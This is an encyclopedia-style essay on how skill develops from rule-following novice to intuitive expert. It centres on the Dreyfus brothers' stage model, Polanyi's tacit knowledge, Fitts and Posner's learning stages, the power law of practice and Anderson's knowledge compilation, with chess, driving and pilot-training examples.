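# Expertise, rule-breaking and predictability: novices, experts and the Dreyfus critique of rule-based models of skill

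## What it means to follow a rule, and what the debate is about

A skill is an ability that improves with practice, such as driving, nursing or playing chess, and expertise is the high level of skill that some people reach after long experience. Teachers usually start learners off with rules. With more experience, learners seem to stop using them, and many experts find it hard to explain what they do instead. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about what changes as people become experts. The answer matters for predicting behavior, since anyone who knows the rules a person follows can often tell what that person will do next. It also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because much early AI research was based on the idea that thinking consists of applying rules.

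The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus gave the argument its best-known form. Hubert (1929–2017), a philosopher, taught at MIT in the 1960s and then at the University of California, Berkeley, for almost fifty years. He worked on phenomenology, the study of experience as people live through it, and above all on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. As Harvard's Department of Philosophy recalled in its *In Memoriam* (2017), he liked to apply their account of human existence to fields outside philosophy, as he tried to do with AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Stuart, his younger brother, is an applied mathematician and operations researcher, who studied mathematical methods for making good decisions. He programmed an early computer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and in 1962 he simplified the derivation of a technique that engineers later used to train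 neural networks. The brothers set out the first version of their model of learning, a sequence of stages from novice upwards, in a report for the US Air Force, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*.

### Two cooks and one pantry

In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (2021), the philosopher B. Scot Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus describe a beginner and an experienced cook looking into the same well-stocked pantry. The beginner cannot tell sage from basil or quinoa from bulgur, and needs either a teacher or a recipe with exact quantities. The experienced cook sees a range of possible dishes and already has a sense of what to do first and when to heat the oven and chop the herbs.

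Suppose the beginner's recipe calls for one cup of lentils, three cups of water and 25 minutes of boiling. These quantities are context-free features, meaning facts that a beginner can pick out without knowing the situation, in this case with just a measuring cup and a clock. A rule, here, is an instruction that uses such features to determine an action. Examples are "Turn off the heat after 25 minutes" and the learner driver's instruction to shift into second gear when the speedometer needle reaches 10.

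Suppose the recipe also tells the cook to fry ginger until it is fragrant. A teacher can't define fragrance by measurement for someone who has never smelled hot ginger, and has to point it out when it happens. The Dreyfuses use "aspect" for a meaningful pattern that people learn to perceive only through experience, and "maxim" for a rule of thumb that refers to aspects. "If the soup is sputtering, it is too thick, so add water" is a maxim. Only someone with some experience of soup can follow it, but people would ordinarily call it a rule too, and this causes a good deal of confusion in the debate.

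"Context-free" is a relative term. Rousse and Dreyfus point out that no driving instructor gives a learner a rule for working out that things in the mirror are behind the car, and no recipe explains how to tell knives from forks. Learners bring those abilities from the rest of life, while a machine starts without them.

Strict rules also leave out relevant facts. Cooking times vary with the pan and the stove. Stuart Dreyfus (2004) notes in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* that a driver who shifts at 10 mph on a steep hill, or with a heavy load, will stall. The experienced cook who works from whatever is in the cupboard somehow copes with facts that no recipe lists, and the dispute is largely about how.

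### Who counts as an expert

Writers on expertise define the word differently. For Rousse and Dreyfus, nearly everyone becomes an expert at something, even if only at walking down a crowded pavement, and the mark of expertise is responding fluently and without deliberation when things go as usual. They acknowledge that the psychologist Anders Ericsson and the philosopher Barbara Montero see a sharper break between everyday and elite abilities. The National Academies' textbook chapter *How Experts Differ from Novices* defines experts as people who can think effectively about problems in their field. Either definition partly answers the question of whether experts think while they perform, so it is safer to identify experts by their results and then ask how they achieve them.

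Chess offers an unusually good measure of results, which is one reason why so much of the evidence comes from it. The Elo system, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number and revises it after every game or tournament. The gap between two players' numbers implies an expected score, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. If the stronger player's advantage is d points, that player's expected score per game is

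E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. An advantage of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to about 0.76, and one of 400 points raises it to about 0.91. Players who score above expectation gain points, and those who score below it lose them. In the United States, a rating from 1800 to 1999 makes a player "Class A", a strong amateur, and 2200 makes a master. Grandmasters, who hold the game's highest title, have generally reached 2500 on the international scale. Because the rating depends only on results against other rated players, and not on how a player finds moves, it can apply to both people and programs, although ratings from separate pools of players are not strictly comparable.

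### Fitting a rule and following one

A person's behaviour can fit a rule without the person following it, though the two are easily confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) begins with someone who writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. If the rule is "add 2", then continuing with 12, 14, 16 accords with it and continuing with 13, 19, 20 does not. Accord is a relation between what a person does and a rule. Yamada (2010) observes in *Rule Following* that every action conforms to infinitely many rules, because any condition that happens to be true can go into the formula "do this if C". A cook who salts the water on a Tuesday, for example, conforms to the rule "if it is Tuesday, salt the water". A person follows a rule only if the rule plays a part in bringing the action about.

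Hubert Dreyfus made the same point with the planets. Their paths satisfy differential equations, but the planets are not solving equations or following rules. His other example was a cyclist, and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had already written down a rule for cycling. In Polanyi (1966), *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, a rider who tips by an angle α at speed v must steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. At twice the speed, the same tilt requires a curve four times as wide. Cyclists stay upright, so their riding fits the formula at least roughly, though hardly any of them have heard of it. Hubert Dreyfus held that the formula describes the rider's competence, meaning what the rider can accomplish, but does not explain what goes on in the rider's brain or mind.

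Conversely, it is hard to work out a rule by watching, because a finite record of behaviour always fits more than one rule. The philosopher Saul Kripke, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, invented an operation called quaddition, which gives the same answers as addition for numbers below 57 and the answer 5 for everything else. Someone who had only seen a child do sums with numbers below 57 could not tell which operation the child had learned. Kripke was raising a puzzle about meaning, but for skill the more practical consequence is that an observer who knows what the teacher taught has an advantage over one who has only watched.

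### Knowledge that a person cannot put into words

The cyclist is also the standard example of tacit knowledge, knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state. Polanyi argued that such knowledge is everywhere. People recognise a familiar face among a million and usually cannot say how. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and their teachers could not have written down what the students learn in that time.

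Polanyi also cited an experiment in which Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not identify them. The psychologist Charles Eriksen disputed the result in 1956 and, by Polanyi's account, confirmed it in 1960. The association was very simple compared with the skills involved in cooking or chess, but the finding makes it plausible that a person can learn to act on a cue without being able to name it.

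Polanyi thought that explicit instruction could help people learn a skill. A learner can memorise a driving manual and try to follow it at the wheel, and over time the learner attends less to the text as the instructions become part of the skill. He also accepted that the knowledge behind a skill can sometimes be stated. He stated the cyclist's formula himself, but argued that reading it will not keep a beginner on the bicycle. Even if an expert cannot say what they know, it is therefore an open question whether someone could write it down for a machine, and much of the debate over AI depends on the answer.

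### Programs with rules and programs without them

Rule-based AI, also called symbolic AI, represents facts as symbols, such as words or logical statements, and derives conclusions from them using rules that a programmer wrote. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Dreyfus and Dreyfus trace its intellectual roots to Thomas Hobbes, who held that reason "is nothing but reckoning", and to Gottfried Leibniz, who hoped to assign every object its own characteristic number.

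An expert system is a rule-based program for one specialised field, such as diagnosing infections. Its builders interview specialists and turn what they learn into many if-then rules, then add a general procedure that chains the rules to reach a conclusion. One for cooking might include the rule "if the sauce is too thin and the guests eat gluten, add flour". "Too thin" is an aspect, so either a person must judge it and type in the answer, or the builders must replace it with a measurement.

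A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and the numbers attached to the connections determine what it does. A training procedure runs through examples and gradually adjusts those numbers until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones, without anyone writing rules for the task. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks.

A neural network runs on an ordinary computer, which carries out arithmetic instructions exactly, so in one sense it too only follows rules. Hubert Dreyfus addressed a version of this point in 1972. He argued that a computer solving the equations for a physical device processes information about the device's physics and chemistry, which is different from the information the device itself processes. The debate is about rules for the task, such as when to give up a bishop or when to take a pan off the heat.

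### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who discuss the Dreyfuses often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is that novices act by rules, so others can predict what they will do. The second is that experts do not act by rules. The third is that a machine that only follows rules cannot be an expert. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

Chess illustrates the claim that novices are predictable because they follow rules. Beginners learn a value for each type of piece and a rule that they should always exchange when the pieces they capture are worth more than the pieces they lose. An opponent who knows that a player obeys this rule can offer a valuable piece as bait, and Stuart Dreyfus writes that such a player is "sure to be the victim of a sacrifice". But people who follow rules can still be hard to predict. Novices forget rules and misapply them, and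 Dreyfus and Dreyfus themselves thought that a novice needs monitoring to bring behaviour into line with the rule. Rules also leave choices open, as when two different exchanges would both win material and the beginner's rule does not determine which to make. To test the claim, a person or program could predict what novices and experts will do, then compare how often the predictions are right for each group.

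The claim about experts is the most ambiguous of the three. It could mean that experts do not consciously consult rules, that nothing in their brains works by applying rules, or that no set of rules would reproduce their choices. Interviews provide evidence about conscious rule-following, as do experiments that distract experts while they perform. Research on memory and the brain can look for hidden rules, and researchers can test whether rules reproduce an expert's choices by writing some and comparing the results. Stuart Dreyfus claims only that experts *normally* do not calculate, and allows that an expert in an unfamiliar situation does. In 1980, Dreyfus and Dreyfus conceded that they had no argument in principle against the idea that the brain stores what a learner has come to recognise in the form of abstract rules. They held only that there was no experimental evidence for it.

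The Dreyfuses relied mainly on performers' descriptions of how a task looks at different levels of skill, because they distrusted laboratory experiments that take a task out of its familiar setting. But if expert knowledge is tacit, experts' descriptions of it may be incomplete or wrong. Polanyi remarked that a cyclist may have "an entirely wrong" idea of how he keeps his balance. A grandmaster's sincere report of having followed no rule is good evidence of what the grandmaster was aware of, but much weaker evidence of what produced the move.

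Experts can be predictable even if they follow no rules. A practised driver who enters a bend too fast lifts her foot from the accelerator without thinking, and a passenger who knows her can predict that she will. How predictable an action is depends on what the observer knows as well as on how the performer arrives at it.

Even if experts do not follow rules, a machine that does might still match them. Astronomers use equations to calculate where a planet will be, although the planet uses none, and a program might likewise reach an expert's results by rules that no expert has ever used. Hubert Dreyfus recognised this, and argued separately against the idea that the mind runs on such rules and against the weaker idea that all orderly behaviour can be written as rules from which a computer could reproduce it. Researchers can build the machines and measure their performance, by chess rating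 or against a panel of doctors, but how far that settles the matter depends on what being an expert requires. If it requires only results, scores are enough. Stuart Dreyfus thinks it also requires emotional involvement, the elation and remorse of someone to whom the outcome matters. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that chess machines are good at attaining their goal but "do not give a damn" about winning, which no rating could confirm or refute.

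## The Fitts and Posner stages: how practice makes performance automatic

Whether experts still use rules depends partly on what practice does to a skill. The best-known account in psychology comes from Paul Fitts, an American who studied skilled movement. In 1964 he divided learning into cognitive, associative and autonomous stages, which he and Michael Posner then presented in their textbook *Human Performance* (1967). By the autonomous stage a skill has reached automaticity, meaning that it needs little attention and no step-by-step control.

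### A tennis serve in three stages

A coach teaching the tennis serve might start with a few rules: stand sideways behind the baseline, hold the racket like a hammer, toss the ball in front of you and hit it at full stretch. In the cognitive stage, the beginner is still working out what to do. Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, summarises Fitts's view that the learner stores the instructions in a form good enough to produce a crude version of the skill, and often repeats them in words while acting. The movement scientist Gabriele Wulf, in *Learning process when acquiring motor skills similar for all individuals*, writes that focusing on each step of the movement takes most of the learner's attention at this point and makes the movement slow and abrupt.

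Their errors are large and vary between attempts. One toss drifts behind the server's head and the next is too low. Some faults come from misunderstanding the coach. Beginners often can't diagnose these faults, so outside help is very useful. In *Understanding motor learning stages improves skill instruction*, the coach Jeffrey Huber lists instruction, slow-motion drills, video and feedback from a coach as highly effective in the cognitive stage, which is also when performance improves most.

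In the associative stage, the server knows how a serve should go and works on producing it. The server stops muttering instructions, merges the toss and the swing into one motion, and gradually finds and corrects errors in the original understanding. Parts of the movement now run automatically, which frees some attention for the target. The server uses feedback to make small adjustments and can get much of it from the flight of the ball.

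A player in the autonomous stage can think about where the opponent is standing while serving. The motion is accurate, takes little muscular effort, and keeps improving slowly, often indefinitely. Huber cites a concert pianist who could do arithmetic while playing. But spare attention can wander, and he gives the example of a wrestler who dominates a match and loses concentration in the last seconds. A faulty movement can become automatic too, and then it feels comfortable, so feedback has to overcome a habit. Huber recommends going back to the earlier stages. In Beijing he watched the Olympic diving champion Tian Liang practise virtually the same drill as a beginner on the next springboard. Some researchers doubt that top performers ever stop attending to what they do.

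The boundaries between the stages are loose. Wulf describes movement in the associative stage as fluid and reliable, while Huber describes it as awkward and disjointed. Huber equates the associative stage with what the psychologist Jack Adams called the "motor stage", whereas Wulf equates the autonomous stage with it. *C-SMB 2.0*, which presents a model of how people learn sequences of key presses, describes the classic scheme as a "loose interpretation of everyday observations" and of data on aimed movements. It adds an opening phase of 10 to 20 trials in which people simply respond to each signal. The stages also have no standard length. According to *The Roles of the Cortical Motor Areas in Sequential Movements*, the fast early phase of learning can fit into a single session for a sequence of finger movements but may last months for an advanced piano piece.

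### Telegraph operators and their plateaus

Seventy years before *Human Performance*, William Lowe Bryan and Noble Harter studied telegraph operators learning Morse code. The operators' sending improved fairly smoothly, but their receiving went through plateaus, long stretches in which they got hardly any faster before speeding up again. Bryan and Harter explained these plateaus in their 1899 paper, *The Acquisition of a Hierarchy of Habits*. A beginner listens for single letters. Once the letters come without effort, the operator starts to hear whole words, and later phrases. Psychologists now call such a unit a chunk, a familiar pattern that a person stores and recognises as one thing. On Bryan and Harter's account, a plateau was the time an operator needed to make the habits at one level automatic enough to support the next.

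Later researchers had trouble finding plateaus. Fitts and Posner reported gradual improvement in almost all motor skills and wrote that there were "no plateaus", and the psychologist Fred Keller spoke of a "phantom plateau". In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) point out that plateaus tend to disappear when learners can rest and know the best method from the start, as participants in laboratory experiments usually do. Outside the laboratory, people may get all they can from one method and improve again only when they find a better one. The telegraph operators' plateaus may therefore have been real but not a necessary part of learning.

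### The power law of practice

If improvement is mostly smooth, a single formula might describe it. The best-known candidate is the power law of practice:

T = a × N^(−b)

Here T is the time a person takes on trial number N, a is the time on the first trial, and b sets how steeply the time falls. If a is 10 seconds and b is 0.3, trial 10 takes 5.0 seconds, trial 100 takes 2.5 and trial 1,000 takes 1.3. Every tenfold increase in practice cuts the time roughly in half, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. The learner saves 5 seconds between trials 1 and 10, but only a little over 1 second between trials 100 and 1,000. Researchers who fit the law to data usually add a constant for the fastest time that practice can reach, since otherwise the predicted time would keep falling toward zero.

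In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom examined 15 experiments on tasks ranging from simple movements to problem solving. They averaged the participants in each experiment, and a power curve fitted the averages better than an exponential curve in all 15. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort objected that the averaging itself had produced this result. An exponential curve has the form

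T = α + β × e^(−rN)

where α is the time after unlimited practice, β is the amount of improvement available and r is the learning rate. On this curve each trial removes the same proportion of the improvement that remains. On a power curve that proportion keeps shrinking, as if the ability to learn were running out.

A made-up case shows how averaging can mislead. Two learners can each cut 10 seconds from their times, and both follow exponential curves. One halves the remaining gap every 10 trials and the other every 100. At the start, their average gap shrinks by about 4 per cent per trial. By trial 100 the fast learner has almost no gap left, so nearly all the remaining improvement comes from the slow learner, and the average gap shrinks by only about 0.7 per cent per trial. The averaged curve slows down like a power law, although each learner's own percentage rate stays the same.

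When Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted curves to each person's data separately in 17 data sets, an exponential curve fitted better than a power law for most participants and conditions. Evans and colleagues, including these three, reanalysed the same data with methods that penalise a formula for being too flexible. Exponential forms performed best in 15 of the 17 sets, and the plain power law in none. The power law also gave implausible estimates. For one person learning a sequence of key presses, it estimated a typical first-trial time of 15.9 seconds, compared with 6.3 seconds for the exponential curve.

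In 13 of the 17 sets the best formula included a delay, so people improved slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Evans and colleagues link this pattern to a change of method. In "alphabet arithmetic", for example, people check statements such as F + 9 = O, at first by counting through the letters. In data that Timothy Rickard published in 2004, 71 per cent of practice series contained a sharp drop in response time, which fits a person switching from counting to remembering the answer. In around half of all the series the person still responded slowly on occasion after the drop. Power and exponential curves cannot describe such jumps, so the jumps are some of the best evidence in the timing data that learning involves distinct stages.

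### Compiled rules and automatic processing

Anderson proposed a mechanism for the change. He distinguished declarative knowledge, the facts a person can state, from procedural knowledge, the know-how a person applies directly. In his theory, know-how consists of "productions", each pairing a condition with an action. A learner first stores instructions as facts and uses general-purpose productions to look them up and act on them. This is flexible but slow, and it fills working memory, the small store of what a person has in mind at the moment.

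Anderson's example is dialling a telephone number. Someone with a new number uses two general productions: dial the first digit, and after each digit dial the next. Practice merges steps that regularly occur together, so that the person dials two digits as a single step. It also writes the particular digits into the production, so the person no longer has to recall them. Repeated merging eventually produces a single production: if the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 432-2815. This production is fast and takes up little working memory, but it works only for Mary's number. Anderson calls this process knowledge compilation, by analogy with translating a computer program into a form that runs directly.

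He saw the same change in a geometry student who was learning the rule that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem that needed the rule, the student reread the rule, lost track, checked it again and matched its parts to the figure one at a time. Four problems later, the student named the rule "right off the top of my head".

On this account, practice compiles rules, whereas the Dreyfuses hold that experts leave them behind. Anderson's theory also offers an explanation of some tacit knowledge. People can occasionally dial a familiar number that they can no longer recite. Anderson thought they had forgotten the stated fact because they had stopped using it, while the procedure survived. An expert who sincerely reports following no rule might be in the same position. However, Anderson's productions are broader than the rules a coach gives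 a beginner. Their conditions can include anything the performer has learned to recognise, and nobody consciously consults the productions.

Compiled rules can also handle exceptions. For example, one rule forms plurals by adding "s", and a more specific rule turns "man" into "men". The specific rule takes precedence if the person has used it often enough to retrieve it in time, which may be why irregular words tend to be common.

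The theory implies that skill should become one-directional, because people can use a fact in either direction but a procedure runs only from condition to action. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill*, tested this in three experiments, with practice spread over four or five days. Participants memorised eight examples, each illustrating a different rule that worked in both directions, and then applied the rules to new cases. They gradually became better at using the rules in the direction they had practised.

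Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin gave a different account in 1977, based on attention. Controlled processing is slow and effortful and handles little at a time. Automatic processing is fast, takes little attention and is hard to suppress. Their participants searched brief displays for characters they were holding in memory. When the same characters were targets throughout, practice removed most of the difficulty added by having more characters to search for. When a character could be a target on one trial and a distraction on the next, that difficulty remained even after long practice. Practice therefore makes performance automatic only when the same cue consistently requires the same response.

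The two accounts are compatible. In Anderson's theory, someone who always looks for A, J and N builds a production for each letter, such as "if it is a J, say yes", and no longer needs to hold the list in mind. If the list keeps changing, such a production will often give the wrong answer.

### Testing whether the stages are real

Other theories of practice have fewer stages. Gordon Logan proposed one continuous process in which each repetition leaves a memory. The first memory to be retrieved supplies the answer, and a larger collection tends to contain one that is retrieved faster. Rickard proposed two stages, calculation and then recall. UC Irvine's *Phases of Learning* (2017), an outline of Caitlin Tenison's research, explains that choosing between such theories has been difficult because it is hard to identify when a person switches from computing an answer to retrieving it.

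In 2016 Tenison and Anderson tried to find the switch with invented sums called pyramid problems. In the problem 8$3, for example, the person adds three numbers counting down from 8, so the answer is 8 + 7 + 6 = 21. Participants solved each practised problem 36 times in a brain scanner. Tenison and Anderson then fitted hidden Markov models, which infer unobserved states from observed data, to the response times. They compared models with one to five states. Three states fitted substantially better than one or two, and adding a fourth or fifth brought no improvement.

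The brain scans supported this interpretation: regions associated with calculation, effortful recall and automatic response were active in the corresponding states. *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation* describes how Tenison's simulation divides each attempt into reading the problem, solving it and responding. In a related analysis with Jon Fincham, Tenison and Anderson found that the move to recall shortened the solving step and the move to automatic response also shortened the reading step.

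These results are good evidence for three stages in learning a single problem. A person who responds to 8$3 automatically still has to calculate the answer to a pyramid problem they have never seen, so one person can be in different stages for different problems. Tennis and chess also contain many separate items, which players learn at different times.

Ryo Maie and Aline Godfroid applied the method to language in *Testing the three-stage model of second language skill acquisition*. Sixty-five English speakers watched a 19-minute lesson on a miniature version of Japanese and then matched sentences to pictures for 528 trials. A three-stage model fitted their response times far better than models with one or two stages. Most participants had left the initial stage by trial 19 and reached the final one by trial 183, though about one in six never reached it. Maie and Godfroid did not fit models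 with four or more stages, so their result is better evidence against fewer than three stages than against more than three.

Some of their findings fit the theory less well. Tenison and Anderson had found that most of the improvement came at the transitions between stages. Maie and Godfroid's learners improved about as much within stages as between them. Their times fell from roughly 8 seconds to 6 during the initial stage, and by another 2 at the transition to the next. Declarative ability, measured with memory tests, also remained useful throughout. The estimated gap in accuracy between people with very high and very low scores narrowed from 8.2 percentage points in the initial stage to 2.6 in the final one, but the high scorers were still about half a second faster at the end. Even practised learners were probably drawing on facts they had memorised, such as what each word meant.

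Researchers have also tested automaticity in surgery, using the NeuroVR virtual-reality simulator. Surgeons removed identical simulated brain tumours, with different tumours in between, and the researchers studied the force they applied. The experts showed significantly more automaticity. This result supports Fitts and Posner's description of the autonomous stage in a skill far more complex than invented sums. Because the study compared people who already differed in experience, it can't show that each surgeon passed through the earlier stages.

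### Erratic beginners and consistent experts

Movements vary a great deal from one attempt to the next in the cognitive stage and little in the autonomous stage. *A shift in task routines during the learning of a motor skill* (2008) reports a late phase of learning in which people made further gains while their performance varied little. This phase came at different points for different people, so the group average hid the gains, much as averaging had distorted the shape of the practice curve.

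Evans and colleagues assumed that as practice shortens response times, their spread shrinks in proportion to the typical time, once the short minimum that any response needs is subtracted. This assumption fitted most of their data well. In their key-press example, the typical time fell from 6.3 seconds on the first trial to an estimated 1.7 seconds after long practice, when the standard deviation was about 0.25 seconds. The same proportion implies a standard deviation of about 1 second on the first trial. The practised performer is therefore about four times as consistent in seconds, but no more consistent relative to the length of the task.

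This complicates the idea that novices are predictable because they follow rules. A rule determines what a beginner tries to do, but the beginner may not yet be able to do it. A coach can predict that a beginner will try to toss the ball forward and hit it at full stretch, but not where the ball will land. The coach can be fairly sure that a practised server's toss will rise to the same spot each time, but has no instruction to help predict which corner the server will choose.

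## The Dreyfus model: from rules to intuition

The Dreyfus brothers worked out their alternative to compiled rules during research for the US Air Force on how to train pilots for emergencies.

In November 1978 the Dreyfus brothers spoke at a conference in San Francisco alongside instructor pilots and psychologists. The proceedings, Lucaccini (1979), *Aircrew Emergency Decision Training*, describe the Air Force's standard method, Boldface, in which pilots memorised the emergency procedures printed in bold in their flight manuals. Instructors tested them often on paper and occasionally in a simulator. For the F-15 fighter, the Air Force had also begun Situational Emergency Training, because a good pilot sometimes has to depart from the memorised response. The brothers went further and advised trainers to avoid even maxims, which they thought engaged the analytical mind and held pilots back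 from mastery. They developed the idea in two reports over the next fifteen months.

### Three models of a pilot in an emergency

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1979), in *The Scope, Limits, and Training Implications of Three Models*, described three ways a pilot might get from seeing a problem to acting on it.

Under the nonsituational model, the pilot works only with context-free features, such as altitude, runway length and whether the fire light is on, and sorts each into a category by rule. Visibility below 1,000 feet might count as "poor", for example, and a runway under 4,000 feet as "short". Together the categories make up a "state", and another rule pairs each state with a response, a particular sequence of movements. If the plane is 200 feet above the start of a short runway, the response might be to pull back on the controls and advance the throttle. An experienced pilot would call this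 a go-around, which means giving up the landing and climbing away to try again. The problem is that the number of states grows quickly. Ten features with three categories each make 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible states.

Under the situational model, the pilot remembers a large number of typical situations, which the brothers called paradigms, and sees the present one as similar to one of them without first working out how they are alike. Each remembered situation is linked to an action and to other situations it tends to turn into. For example, a pilot landing in a strong crosswind has to point the nose partly into the wind, at what is called the crab angle. If the pilot cannot correct that angle and stay on the approach path, the landing no longer looks normal, and the pilot is reminded of a different situation, whose linked action is the go-around. These memories need not be copies of actual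 flights. The brothers cited an experiment by Michael Posner in which people saw distorted versions of a figure and later picked out the undistorted original as the best example, even if they had never seen it.

In the intermediate model, a pilot remembers only a few rough types of situation, so "normal landing" covers many cases that require different actions. The pilot has to notice aspects, such as being high on the approach, by comparing them with examples an instructor has pointed out, and then use a maxim to choose what to do. With more experience, "normal landing" splits into narrower types, such as "normal landing with a strong crosswind on a short runway". Eventually each type requires only one action, and the pilot no longer needs the maxim. The brothers use this splitting to explain how a person could outgrow rules. Because many combinations of aspects require the same action,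 a pilot needs to remember far fewer situations than the number of combinations a rule-writer would have to cover.

The same pilot can act in all these ways. An experienced pilot in an unfamiliar plane may know at once which manoeuvre is needed, but have to think about which controls produce it. If nothing in memory fits, the pilot may reason from the instruments that a vital control has failed and then eject, as instructed.

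Each model implies its own kind of training. A nonsituational instructor teaches the facts that define each type of emergency. The brothers expected this to produce "advanced novice" behaviour at best, because pilots who learn to distinguish more emergencies must also check more facts, which takes time. Instructors also recognise emergencies by similarity, so the facts they list only approximate what they themselves respond to. An intermediate instructor describes each emergency in realistic detail and helps the trainee form maxims. This should make recognition almost instant, though the pilot may lose time recalling the right maxim. A situational instructor uses many more scenarios, each calling for one recovery plan, so that trainees can do without maxims. The brothers recommended a cockpit trainer, and wanted instructors to say "You are..." and never "The plane is...", so that trainees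 would imagine themselves in danger.

They thought Boldface suited beginners and should help more of them survive. But it did not teach pilots to recognise situations, since its emergencies were always obvious failures of a particular system. Carl Castore, a psychologist who was interviewing pilots, similarly said at the conference that Boldface gives an inexperienced pilot something to do right away.

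The brothers' ranking of the three kinds of training was a prediction, and they proposed a way to test part of it. Researchers could measure trainees' stress during scenarios as a sign of emotional involvement, then check whether the more involved trainees later handled the same emergencies better.

They also argued that a skilled pilot's rules had not simply become unconscious. Performance changes in style as well as speed, and a skilled person who attends to the elementary movements may do worse than a beginner. A touch typist who tries to recall which finger types "b" often can't. They added that instructor pilots, unlike students, scanned their instruments in no regular pattern. These observations count against the idea that experts unconsciously run through the beginner's rules, but not against Anderson's theory, in which practice transforms the rules.

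Another speaker at the conference, Antonio Leal, had contrary evidence. He interviewed Navy helicopter pilots and found that their decisions generally matched well-known decision rules, such as accepting the first option that is good enough. The pilots did not know the formal rules and were not trying to follow them. It may therefore have been possible to describe their choices with rules, whatever process produced them.

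### Five stages from four changes

In their 1980 report, Dreyfus and Dreyfus expanded the three models into five stages: novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. They built the stages from four mental functions, each with a primitive and a sophisticated form. In recollection, past experience enables a person to pick out context-free features at first and aspects later. In recognition, the person either takes in the parts one by one or sees the whole situation, with some parts standing out as important. Decision is either analytical or intuitive. Awareness is either monitoring, in which part of the mind watches the performance, or absorbed.

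| Function | Novice | Competent | Proficient | Expert | Master |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection | Non-situational | Situational | Situational | Situational | Situational |
| Recognition | Decomposed | Decomposed | Holistic | Holistic | Holistic |
| Decision | Analytical | Analytical | Analytical | Intuitive | Intuitive |
| Awareness | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | Absorbed |

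One function changes at each step. Four functions with two forms each could combine in 16 ways, but the brothers held that each change requires the ones above it in the table, which leaves five combinations. This order is the boldest part of the model. The model would be wrong if someone regularly decided intuitively while still seeing a situation piece by piece, or became fully absorbed while still working from rules.

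The brothers illustrated the stages with a person learning a second language. The novice knows rules for producing noises that seem meaningless but get results. The competent speaker hears and uses meaningful phrases. The proficient speaker combines phrases into whole sentences, with subordinate clauses, to describe situations or make requests. The expert responds to situations with the right words without consciously using rules.

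Proficiency changes what seems important to a pilot. A proficient pilot who intends to land notices the crab angle and ignores the ground beyond the far end of the runway. If the approach goes badly and the pilot considers a go-around, that ground becomes crucial. Expert pilots reported that they no longer felt they were flying an airplane, but simply that they were flying. Some had also found, disconcertingly, that they flew worse when they suddenly began reflecting on what they were doing. In the 1980 version of the model, mastery meant moments when experts stopped monitoring their performance and became so absorbed that it rose above its usual level, rather than a higher level of ability.

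### How the stages changed

The brothers revised the scheme in *Mind Over Machine* (1986), the book that made it widely known. They kept five stages but now called them novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. The table below gives Stuart Dreyfus's 2004 summary of the later version, with the nearest 1980 stage beside each stage.

| Later stage | Nearest stage in 1980 | Elements noticed | Perspective | Decision | Commitment |
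|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Novice | Context-free | None | Analytic | Detached |
| Advanced beginner | Competent | Context-free and situational | None | Analytic | Detached |
| Competent | None | Context-free and situational | Chosen | Analytic | Detached in understanding and deciding, involved in the outcome |
| Proficient | Proficient | Context-free and situational | Experienced | Analytic | Involved in understanding, detached in deciding |
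| Expert | Expert | Context-free and situational | Experienced | Intuitive | Involved |

"Competent" has two meanings in the Dreyfus model. In 1980 it described someone who had begun to recognise aspects, which is what marks the advanced beginner in the 1986 version. From 1986 it described someone who copes with too many features and aspects by choosing a plan, or "perspective", that determines which ones matter. The 1980 scheme had no such stage. The revision also dropped the pattern of one change per step, because a learner who becomes competent starts both to choose a perspective and to care about the result in a new way.

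The brothers later brought mastery back as a sixth stage, with a new meaning that Rousse and Dreyfus explain in their 2021 chapter. The master of 1980 had stopped deliberating. Rousse and Dreyfus treat absorption, or "flow", as a passing state of heightened expertise that nobody can choose to enter. Their master is an expert who is dissatisfied with what normally works, and who holds back from the intuitive response to deliberately try another perspective. Masters usually do this in practice sessions, because their performance may get worse for a while. One of their examples is Dick Fosbury, who saw that the new foam landing mats allowed high jumpers to land on their backs, and who won the 1968 Olympic title by jumping that way.

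### One driver on the way to expertise

A learner driver starts by changing gear according to the speedometer, and becomes an advanced beginner when she can use the sound of the engine. Her instructor's maxim is to shift up when the engine sounds as if it is racing and down when it sounds as if it is straining. She learns those sounds from a few good examples, as no list of features could define them. She also learns to recognise the tilted head of a driver looking at a phone, and to keep her distance.

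A learner driver soon has more things to attend to than she can handle. Once competent, she leaves the freeway on a curved off-ramp, considers her speed, the road surface and the cars around her, and concludes that she is going too fast. She then has to decide whether to ease off the accelerator, lift her foot altogether or brake. Nobody can give her rules for choosing a perspective in every case, because there are more kinds of situation than anyone could list. She has to take responsibility for the choice, and is relieved if she gets round smoothly and shaken if she starts to skid. An observer who knows every rule she was taught still can't predict from them which plan she will choose.

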